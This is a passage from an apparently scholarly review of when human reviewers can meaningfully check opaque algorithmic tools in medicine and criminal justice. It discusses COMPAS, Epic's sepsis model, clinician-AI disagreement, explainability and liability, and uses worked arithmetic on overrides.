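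Cutts draws on a long line of research that compares formulas with experts. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a formula's predictions of the first-term grades of 162 college students with those of counsellors. The formula used only school rank and an aptitude test score, while the counsellors also had interviews and further tests. The formula did slightly better. Its two inputs accounted for 31% of the variation in the students' grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had given those two facts too much weight and made no systematic use of their other information.

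Cutts's courtroom example is TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people and whose code is secret. In *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a murder case, it linked the defendant to DNA from under the victim's fingernail. The stated chance that the DNA was someone else's was 1 in 189 billion. The defence objected that no outside scientist could check the program without its code. The appeal court answered that scientists can test a program's reliability without seeing the code. Cutts agrees, if the tests are good enough. Jurors may still consider the program's margin of error when deciding guilt, but they should not make their own estimate of the DNA match. The chapter's published summary goes further than its text and rejects any use of opaque statistical software to decide how to treat people.

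Cutts makes an exception for predictions of what a person will do, such as commit a crime or misuse a drug. She thinks accuracy is not enough here, because people should have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing differently. For example, the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire, counts a family history of drug abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse in childhood, neither of which a patient can change. Its author intended it to identify patients who need closer observation, but some doctors use it to refuse or withdraw pain medication.

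For such predictions Cutts sets three conditions:

- the tool is accurate and spreads its errors evenly;
- the prediction rests only on what the person has done;
- the person had a fair opportunity to learn that those actions could have this result.

An investigator can check the second condition without access to the code by changing one input at a time, such as removing the family history, and seeing whether the score changes. Cutts says COMPAS fails this condition because its assessments include facts such as family background and the defendant's friends. She would give its scores no weight, however carefully a judge treats them.

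The method works only if the investigator can run the software on altered cases, which the owner of a secret program may not allow. It can also miss indirect effects, since a tool that ignores family background may still use an address that closely tracks it. The condition itself is very strict. The printed COMPAS formula for violence begins with age, which nobody chooses, so a risk score would fail the condition even if it used only age and past convictions. Cutts recognises that the problem is wider than software, since Wisconsin judges may also consider a defendant's education.

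### When overrides help

Cutts's dilemma compares the tool alone with the person alone and leaves out a third arrangement, in which the tool's output stands unless the reviewer has a particular reason to reject it. Suppose a patient's sepsis score jumps because of a fast heartbeat, and the nurse knows the patient has just climbed the stairs with a physiotherapist. The nurse might predict sepsis less accurately than the software across a whole ward and still be right to dismiss this alert. Sarbin's experiment did not test this arrangement, because his counsellors made their own predictions instead of correcting the formula's.

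Whether such corrections help overall depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong output always produces the right answer, and rejecting a correct one always produces an error. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and rejects a share *r* of its correct outputs, review raises accuracy when

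(1 − a) × c > a × r

If a tool gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a reviewer who catches 40% of the 100 errors adds 40 correct decisions. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 correct outputs, the loss is 45 and the total falls to 895. At 2%, the loss is only 18 and the total rises to 922. The gains and losses balance when the reviewer wrongly rejects about 4.4% of correct outputs.

A reviewer can improve a weak tool and make a strong one worse. The table shows what happens when the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs:

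| Tool alone: right in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 | 35 | 785 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

As tools improve, reviewers therefore need to override more selectively. Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right. In the example with 900 correct outputs, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of them makes 85 overrides, of which 40 (47%) are right. At 2%, 40 of 58 overrides (69%) are right. A hospital that records its overrides and later learns what happened to the patients can check whether it meets this condition without any explanation from the system.

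Counting cases in this way treats all errors as equally bad. If the 40 errors caught were missed infections and the 45 wrong rejections led only to unnecessary blood tests, most doctors would want the review even though it lowers accuracy. The hospital then has to weight each kind of error by the harm it does before comparing the errors caught with the wrong rejections.

The other half of the dilemma, that people should drop a tool that does worse than they do, is also too simple. A thermometer alone is much less reliable than a doctor for identifying sepsis, but doctors still use thermometers. A weak source can improve a decision if it adds information that the doctor does not already have. Cutts's argument is stronger when a tool performs badly and its users cannot tell which of its outputs to doubt.

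### The Epic sepsis model

These arguments all assume that someone knows how accurate the tool is where it is used. The critic Blackman and Veerapen quote on the failed eye-disease system in Thailand argues that a drug's effect often holds outside the trial, but an AI model's performance can drop sharply even in another hospital in the same city.

In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading seller of electronic records to American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a regression with fixed weights. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Results from later tests elsewhere varied, and *Patient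 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Part of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A buyer can therefore learn little from an accuracy figure without knowing which outcome the developer predicted.

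The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could partly reflect what they already suspected. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the likely reasons for the poor results. A doctor who saw the list of inputs could have raised the concern before any test, which counts partly against the Validation View, but only a test could show how much it mattered.

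In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four American health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits, and ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

Performance still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed an alarm threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases than it expected. At these settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right most of the time but would miss every case the model had caught, so a simple count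 of correct overrides is a poor guide here.

All four systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so the results do not show how it performs without tuning. The researchers also did not measure whether it saved lives. Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic who argues that accuracy alone does not improve patients' health, partly because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgement.

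### Testing and monitoring on site

Defenders of tested accuracy can accept most of this evidence. Durán and Jongsma say that a system's reliability differs between institutions, and London wants developers to test systems on varied data, compare them with current care in trials, and keep auditing them after hospitals adopt them. On this reading, the first Epic model failed because hospitals relied on it without enough testing. Explanations would not necessarily have prevented the failure. MELD, a score that ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant, is a published formula, but researchers found a problem with it by counting deaths. In a study Cutts cites, women had a 19% higher risk of dying on the waiting list than men with the same score.

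Many hospitals do not do this testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which only 61% of hospitals with predictive models checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias, with lower rates in poorer and rural areas. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of American hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that sold them their records system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using its first sepsis model, and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals,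 were using the second.

Small hospitals may not have enough patients to test a model precisely. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them sees 60 cases a year. If the model catches 36 of these, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 48% to 72%. Similar hospitals could pool their results, but this might hide differences between them.

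Monitoring also becomes harder once staff act on the outputs. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order both. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. Courts have a more basic difficulty, because a judge who imprisons a high-risk defendant will not learn whether that person would have reoffended if released.

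## The view that a reviewer needs to know the system's reasons

Validation can show how often a system is right, but a reviewer has to decide whether it is right about a particular patient or defendant. A reviewer who agrees with the system's output may see no need to ask for the reasons behind it, but one who disagrees has to choose between the output and their own judgment. Several philosophers and doctors argue that nobody can make that choice well without knowing the reasons for the output.

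### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same patch of skin differently, with about equal confidence. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) takes this case from *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020). The algorithm may have picked up a sign of cancer that the dermatologist missed, or it may have reacted to something irrelevant, such as a pen mark on the skin. If she knew which, she could look again at the right spot. Without knowing this, she cannot tell how much to lower her confidence in her own diagnosis.

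Grote and Berens think that deferring to the algorithm can seem reasonable, because its developers probably trained and tested it on the judgements of several experts. But according to the summary in Econsalut's *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), they also warn that deferring blurs who is accountable and exposes patients to risk, and that the uncertainty can push doctors into overcautious and therefore worse diagnoses. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) argue that this could happen because doctors who expect to have to defend every disagreement with the machine will hesitate to propose a rare disease, even when the patient has it.

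Kempt and his co-authors describe three patients at a breast clinic. In the first case, the doctor has copied down the wrong treatment history and the software is right. In the second, the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who has no complaints. In the third, the doctor sees no cancer, the software reports an early one, and neither has made an identifiable mistake. The first two conflicts end when someone finds the error. Kempt and his co-authors argue that in the third, the doctor can meaningfully disagree only if she can understand how the software arrived at its result. An unexplained output also makes it harder for her to work out which case she is facing.

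Some invented numbers show why this matters so much for review. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 scans and the doctor about 850, and that their errors are independent:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 765 | 135 |
| Software wrong | 85 | 15 |

The doctor and the system agree on 780 scans, so the doctor's review doesn't change the result for those, including the 15 where both are wrong. Any benefit has to come from the 220 scans on which they disagree.

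The doctor does have a principled way to choose in those cases. The software is right in 135 of the 220 disagreements (61%), so she should side with it if she knows nothing else. But if she always does so, she gets 900 correct results, exactly what the software achieves without her, and her review adds nothing. She would get 850 if she always trusted herself, and 985 if she could always tell which of them was right. To improve on the software, she needs information that distinguishes one disagreement from another.

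A reviewer can sometimes judge a system's output without an explanation. A nurse who knows that a patient has just climbed the stairs, for example, can dismiss a sepsis alert without one. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) discusses a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. Radiologists reading chest CT scans could investigate an unexplained mark by scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing earlier images. Radiologists in the other two departments accepted or dismissed the output without examining it. Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to the images, because a single X-ray of a hand gives a radiologist almost nothing to check a mark against. The departments may differ in other ways too, but their account is plausible. It suggests that reviewers most need the system's reasons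 when they have little evidence beyond what the system has already processed.

### Sending disagreements to a second doctor

Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel (2021) point out in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a doctor cannot do this with software, which does not respond to reasons. Letting the doctor change the software's settings would not help, because she could keep adjusting them until it agreed with her.

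Kempt and Nagel compare the situation to that of a doctor who asks a trusted colleague for a second opinion and gets a conflicting diagnosis, but the colleague dies before explaining it. They hold that the first doctor may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis. She would hardly ignore it, though, and would ask someone else for an opinion.

They propose the same solution for AI and call it the "rule of disagreement". If the system's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, another doctor must give a second opinion. If they agree, no further action is needed. A hospital that now has two doctors read every scan could use the software as the second reader and call on another doctor only when the software and the first doctor disagree.

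Under this rule, a second doctor who is also right 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first doctor's, settles 187 of the 220 disagreements correctly. That brings the total to 952 correct, compared with 900 for the software alone, and requires 220 extra readings and no explanation. But the second doctor may tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If she correctly reads only 40% of the scans that the first doctor got wrong, while her overall accuracy stays at 85%, the total drops to about 898, slightly below what the hospital would get by always following the software.

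Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and a system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, by coincidence, or because both are wrong. If agreements also need a second doctor, the rule saves no time. They are right that agreement proves little by itself, but checking every agreement would be a poor use of doctors' time in the example. A second doctor who read all 780 agreed scans would catch about 13 of the 15 errors, but would wrongly dispute about 115 of the 765 correct results. Checking agreements becomes more worthwhile if the doctor and the software tend to fail on the same scans, because more of the agreed results would then be wrong.

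A more practical weakness is that the doctor might look at the machine's answer first and fit her own diagnosis to it, so that no disagreement appears. Kempt and Nagel (2021) admit this in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*. They suggest software that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made, and they also appeal to doctors' professional ethics. The software fix is more dependable, since a busy doctor may not notice that she is adjusting her view.

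*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* says that second opinions are also resource-intensive and that the second doctor may bring in their own subjectivity. Pozzi and her co-authors invent a case in which waiting for a second opinion could be dangerous. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. A colleague might arrive too late, or propose yet another treatment.

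Pozzi and colleagues think doctors should sometimes treat such a disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty instead of trying to settle who is right. Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. This advice is sensible, but it works only if she knows roughly what the recommendation takes into account. If the software did not use the history of bleeding, its recommendation gives her no reason to accept a higher risk of bleeding. If it used that history and still recommended the full dose, she has good reason to reconsider. Pozzi and colleagues also say that the right response depends on whether the disagreement is about the evidence, the weight it deserves or what matters to the patient. Dr Parker therefore needs at least a list of the system's inputs, and often more.

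### Colleagues are opaque too

Human experts often cannot say how they reach their judgements either. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance, and other doctors act on the report without being able to reconstruct the reasoning. Bearman and Ajjawi, two education researchers discussed by Hanhart and Zohar, conclude that trying to see inside the black box is a mistake and that professionals should learn to work with opaque systems.

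Hanhart and Zohar answer that a model differs from a colleague in three ways:

- a doctor can question a colleague, argue with them and hold them responsible;
- a colleague's mistakes vary from case to case, whereas a model can fail for a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it;
- a model earns its credentials on a population, while the doctor has to decide about one person.

Only the first of these is a strong argument for explanations. Hospitals can compare error rates to find errors that affect whole groups, as researchers did with the liver transplant score. A colleague's track record is also based on many past patients.

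Even the first difference is less clear than it looks, because people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement, yet others rely on them. This is reasonable when the listener can check the explanation. If a colleague says that a nodule has a ragged edge, the doctor can look at the edge, and a ragged edge is evidence of cancer even if something else first made the colleague suspect it.

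The comparison with colleagues therefore lowers the standard that a system's reasons have to meet, but it doesn't show that reviewers can do without reasons. To settle a disagreement, a doctor needs a reason she can test against the patient or the scan, and this may be much easier to supply than a faithful account of everything that happened inside the model.

### Answering for an unexplained output

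Doctors also have to account for their decisions after something goes wrong. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes the usual expectation that doctors can set out, or at least reconstruct, the steps that led to a diagnosis. Critics of opaque systems argue that it is unfair to hold people answerable for a judgement when they cannot see the reasons for it.

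Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, develop this argument for British hospitals. They imagine a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department feeling unwell, tired and mildly confused. Her vital signs are borderline. The triage software rates her as low risk for sepsis, so senior doctors see other patients first, and some hours later she goes into septic shock. She takes beta-blockers, which had kept her heart rate down, and the software gives a lot of weight to a fast heartbeat. Nobody at the hospital can find out why the software discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to say how the model works.

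In Britain, a statutory duty of candour requires healthcare organisations to tell patients the known facts about serious safety incidents truthfully and to apologise. This hospital can tell the woman what happened but not why the software rated her as low risk. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty, in which doctors may lack an answer but can keep looking for one. Here the product's design prevents them from looking. Ibrahim and Hudson conclude that hospitals should presume such a system unacceptable in high-risk care if it foreseeably prevents staff from justifying decisions to patients. They do not object to an opaque program that predicts missed appointments, because its mistakes hurt nobody.

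Their request is fairly modest. They want staff to be able to learn which clinical features drove the output, what the system's reasoning was in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for patients like the one at hand. Validation by itself can establish the last of these.

Ibrahim and Hudson's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The investigation stops largely because of the vendor's refusal, which a purchasing contract could prevent. The staff also decided to delay senior review of a confused patient because of a score, and they can explain and answer for that decision. If the vendor had told them that the score depended heavily on heart rate, or if the hospital had tested the software separately on patients taking beta-blockers, the staff would have had a reason to distrust the score in this case. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that the duty of candour does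 not demand certainty. A hospital that honestly says it doesn't know why the software gave a low rating may have met the legal duty, though the patient may reasonably want more.

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that patients need to understand why a decision fits their own values, and that a transparent algorithm is neither necessary nor always enough for this. A doctor can explain why surgery suits a patient who dreads years of medication, even if opaque software helped estimate the survival rates. But this argument is of little use to the woman with sepsis, who is asking why nobody treated her in time, not whether a treatment suited her values.

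The argument is strongest when the doctor wants to reject an output. Kempt and colleagues give the doctor the final decision, including a "prerogative to be wrong", because software cannot take responsibility. They also say that she should not dismiss a reasonable output without giving adequate reasons. If the system gives no grounds for its output, she can defend her own diagnosis but can't show where the system went wrong. If she follows the output and it is wrong, she can at least point to the system's accuracy. This imbalance gives her an incentive to follow the system, and worries about liability may strengthen that incentive. Hospitals could reduce the imbalance by accepting a well-documented independent judgement as a sufficient reason for an override.

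### Avoiding opaque models

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. A doctor or judge who disagrees with an interpretable model's score can find the input or rule responsible. Rudin also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, which would answer London's charge of a "lethal prejudice". She reasons that many models tend to fit the same data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She makes this claim mainly for records in which each entry already has a meaning, such as age, blood pressure or the number of past arrests. Blackman and Veerapen quote a summary of another of her arguments, that many seemingly powerful models get their results by overfitting, or learning quirks of the benchmark data that will not recur elsewhere.

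The two-input formula that nearly matched COMPAS supports her view less than it seems to, because COMPAS is probably a simple model itself, so the comparison does not show how simple models compare with deep learning.

Scans are a harder test for transparent models, because a single pixel in a mammogram means nothing by itself and a developer has no ready-made facts to put into a short formula. Hatherley and his co-authors still list the weaker performance of transparent models among the technical problems researchers must overcome. The size of the gap between transparent and opaque models depends on the task, so a small gap on arrest records is not evidence of a small gap on mammograms. A hospital can measure the gap only by running both kinds of model on the same patients.

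An interpretable model could be worth using even if it is somewhat less accurate, provided that reviewers catch more of its errors. Suppose an opaque model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and an interpretable one in 870, and reviewers wrongly reject 3% of the correct outputs from each. If reviewers catch 20 of the opaque model's 100 errors, 893 cases are right after review. To match this with the interpretable model, they would have to catch about 49 of its 130 errors, or 38% instead of 20%. If readable reasons help reviewers catch more than that, the less accurate model is the better choice. If they help less, London is right, and patients are worse off with the interpretable model. Rudin's case is therefore strongest where the two models are almost equally accurate, because it then doesn't depend on how well reviewers use the reasons they are given.

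### Secrecy as the decision-maker's choice

Companies and public bodies also keep simple systems secret, and accuracy does not justify this. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat this kind of opacity as a choice by decision-makers, who include both a system's developers and the organisations that use it. They regard these decision-makers as agents who are supposed to act for the public. Such agents may serve themselves instead, and secrecy makes this hard to detect.

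Decision-makers usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would give away a trade secret, or that people would "game" the system by changing their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both harms can be real, but they do not think courts and regulators should accept the claims without scrutiny. Gaming is a weak reason to keep much of COMPAS secret, for example, because defendants cannot change facts such as their age at first arrest.

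They propose using error rates to decide when to demand more disclosure. Publishing error rates reveals no trade secrets and does not help anyone game the system. If the errors affect one social group much more than others, or skew strongly towards one kind of mistake, the law should presume that the decision-maker must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. Different audiences could receive the extra information in different forms. For example, a court might let an independent expert examine a formula without revealing it to competitors.

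This proposal combines the case for testing with the case for reasons, and it would suit a tool like COMPAS well. But it requires someone to measure the errors first, which Wisconsin had not done when its courts began to use the scores. It also can't make a complex model readable, though Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers can still disclose a good deal about such models, including the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices.

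### The defence of imperfect explanations

If a model remains opaque, the reviewer can get its reasons only from a post hoc explanation. Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong, because one that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Other critics call such explanations "fool's gold". Hatherley and his co-authors cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

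Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful in every detail. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. Holm makes the same point with the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules but still helps explain how gases behave. If an explanation lets a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, she has some grasp of what the system responds to and can decide how much weight to give its output. Hatherley and colleagues would combine such explanations with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. They do not claim that this fully solves the problem of opacity, and they admit that explanations can be biased or encourage overreliance. But human explanations have the same faults, and Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher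 standard.

They are right that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Suppose a heat map highlights a label at the edge of an X-ray. The radiologist can test whether the label led to the flag by covering it and running the software again. If the score drops sharply, she has a good reason to dismiss the flag, even though the map left out most of the calculation.

The map is less successful when the highlighted area is medically relevant. If it highlights the same faint shadow that the radiologist has judged harmless, she still doesn't know what the software found there. Holm calls this the interpretability gap and warns that doctors will tend to fill it with whatever they themselves find important. The explanation may then strengthen her existing view without giving her new evidence for it. Holm suggests adding text that names the features involved, but that text would also come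 from a method that can be wrong.

The comparison with the gas law also sets a demanding standard, as Holm recognises. Physicists trust the law because they have tested it and know when it fails. An explanation method needs similar tests on the particular system it is meant to explain. For instance, researchers could alter the highlighted regions in many scans and check whether the scores change more than they do after equal changes elsewhere. Experiments on whether explanations help doctors have given conflicting results, and a method that passes the technical test may still not improve their decisions.

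## The view that individual reviewers cannot be the main safeguard

Explanations help only reviewers who have time to read them and freedom to act on them. Some critics therefore doubt that checking outputs one at a time can protect patients and defendants, even with explanations. They want hospitals, public agencies and manufacturers to provide most of the protection before an output reaches a reviewer.

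### What oversight policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores for courts and child welfare. They took three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does.
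- Fourteen insist that a person keeps discretion over the decision. The *Loomis* ruling belongs here.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information, but none defines the word precisely.

Green thinks the restrictions on fully automated decisions are easy to evade, because a clerk who approves every output without reading it technically complies with most of them. Many of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but people have to know they have this right, and the decision may harm them before the review happens. He thinks discretion does little good because most research finds that people override algorithms in the wrong cases. He doubts that "meaningful" review would do better, since people tend to rely on a machine's advice even after training.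 But he also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Green also draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation". An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. That is difficult but not impossible, because a less accurate doctor can still be right in cases the software gets wrong, as in the example of the 1,000 scans.

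### How review can excuse a faulty tool

Green also argues that oversight policies make bad tools acceptable. When critics point out a tool's mistakes, the agency can answer that its staff are free to override it. Green replies that an agency that distrusts a tool this much should improve it or stop using it. Likewise, if the tool leaves out an important factor, the agency should add it.

A promise that reviewers can override a tool cannot replace testing it. Wisconsin's courts relied on such a promise when they allowed COMPAS scores that nobody had validated in the state. But developers can't anticipate every fact that might matter, such as a patient having just climbed the stairs, so even a well-designed tool will sometimes need correcting.

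Officials can also use the reviewer to claim credit and avoid blame. Austria's employment service praises the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but calls it only a "second opinion" when people object to it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he said that the software had not failed and blamed the investigators, as did the three companies behind the system. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

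The detective should have checked the match, and the department could reasonably discipline him for not doing so. But Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they gave the detective a tool with that error rate. Officials in these cases did defend poor tools by pointing to human review, but the cases don't show how many agencies would have dropped such tools if no policy had allowed that defence.

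### The thyroid nodule

In medicine, too, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in *The BMJ*, argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Doctors may be the only check on some tools, because many emergency departments use risk scores that no regulator has examined, and general practices use general-purpose chatbots that are often unregulated.

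They describe an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She sees a lump she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and further unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the lump then turns out to be cancer, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable.

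Suppose, for illustration, that missing a cancer does 20 times as much harm to a patient as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then in the patient's interest if the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. But suppose a missed cancer is as bad for the doctor as for the patient, while an unnecessary biopsy is only a tenth as bad for her, because patients rarely sue over a test that comes back clear. It is then in her own interest to order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 0.5%.

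Between those two thresholds, the doctor has a reason to order biopsies that are bad for her patients. If 1,000 flagged lumps each have a 2% chance of being cancer, a biopsy of every one finds 20 cancers and gives 980 people an unnecessary biopsy. If each unnecessary biopsy counts as one unit of harm, testing every lump causes 980 units, compared with 400 from leaving them all alone and missing the 20 cancers.

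This can happen without automation bias. The doctor may be fairly sure that the flag is wrong and still order the biopsy, so training her to be more sceptical would change little. An explanation might help by giving her something to write in the notes. The same pressure towards more testing would encourage her to override the tool if it cleared a lump that worried her, since an extra biopsy has few consequences for her.

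### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person takes the blame, which protects the organisations that designed and chose the system.

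The medical version of the term is "liability sink". *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the usual arrangement reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the software while leaving them legally accountable for the result. It adds that this could worsen clinicians' distress after a patient is harmed, and leaves them less able to respond to what patients want. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes a similar problem in a passage quoted by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk. A doctor who rejects a correct output may be accused of negligence, and one who follows a wrong output becomes the obvious person to sue.

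Professional rules can reinforce this. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the federation of American state medical boards adopted a policy in 2024 that physicians "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" from their use of AI. The policy also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

Making doctors pay for a product's errors is unfair to them, and it also leaves the vendor with less reason to prevent those errors, which doctors can't fix by retraining the software themselves. In 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, proposed dividing liability differently. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate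 responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that settle who bears the cost of a claim.

The AMA has an interest in spreading liability beyond its members. It also wants doctors to keep their authority. In another of its 2026 frameworks, covered in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), it insists that they remain central to care. The two demands are compatible if each party answers for what it controls. A vendor that hides a known weakness should be liable for the resulting errors, and a doctor who ignores a patient's obvious symptoms should still answer for that.

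### Reviewers who are overloaded or absent

In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review more symbolic than protective. They say, as the BMJ article does, that clinicians lack the time to question outputs properly, and add that clinicians in many poorer countries care for extraordinarily large numbers of patients. Their more distinctive argument is that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will not detect "intersectional" harms, which fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

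A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a tool misses 10% of ill patients overall but 30% of ill older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees five such women a year can expect the tool to miss one or two of them a year, rather than the one every two years expected at the overall rate, and may never learn about the misses. A group of hospitals with 500 such patients could find about 150 misses instead of the expected 50, but only if they look at that combination of age, sex and ethnicity. Developers give them little subgroup data to help with this. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a study of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, which found that fewer than a third reported performance by sex and under a quarter by age.

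The law professor Nicholson Price has made the most detailed case against relying on clinicians. His *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) describes three levels of control: national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that installs a system, and the individual clinician who uses it. Regulators and hospitals leave much of the work to the clinician, who is poorly prepared for it. Small hospitals depend on clinicians most, because they can't afford specialists to test software.

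Price also points out that there may be no suitable clinician to check the results. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that can do part of an ophthalmologist's work. A town without an ophthalmologist could benefit greatly from it, but not if an ophthalmologist has to confirm every result. Explanations from the tool would make no difference, because nobody in the town could assess them.

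### Justifying the tool and its review in advance

Green proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and the planned human review in writing before it uses either. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run unsupervised or to abandon them.

The agency would begin by asking whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the tool is. Green puts facial recognition by the police in this category. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

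| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool makes most or all of the decision | People decide, with help from the tool if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, with help from the tool if research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |

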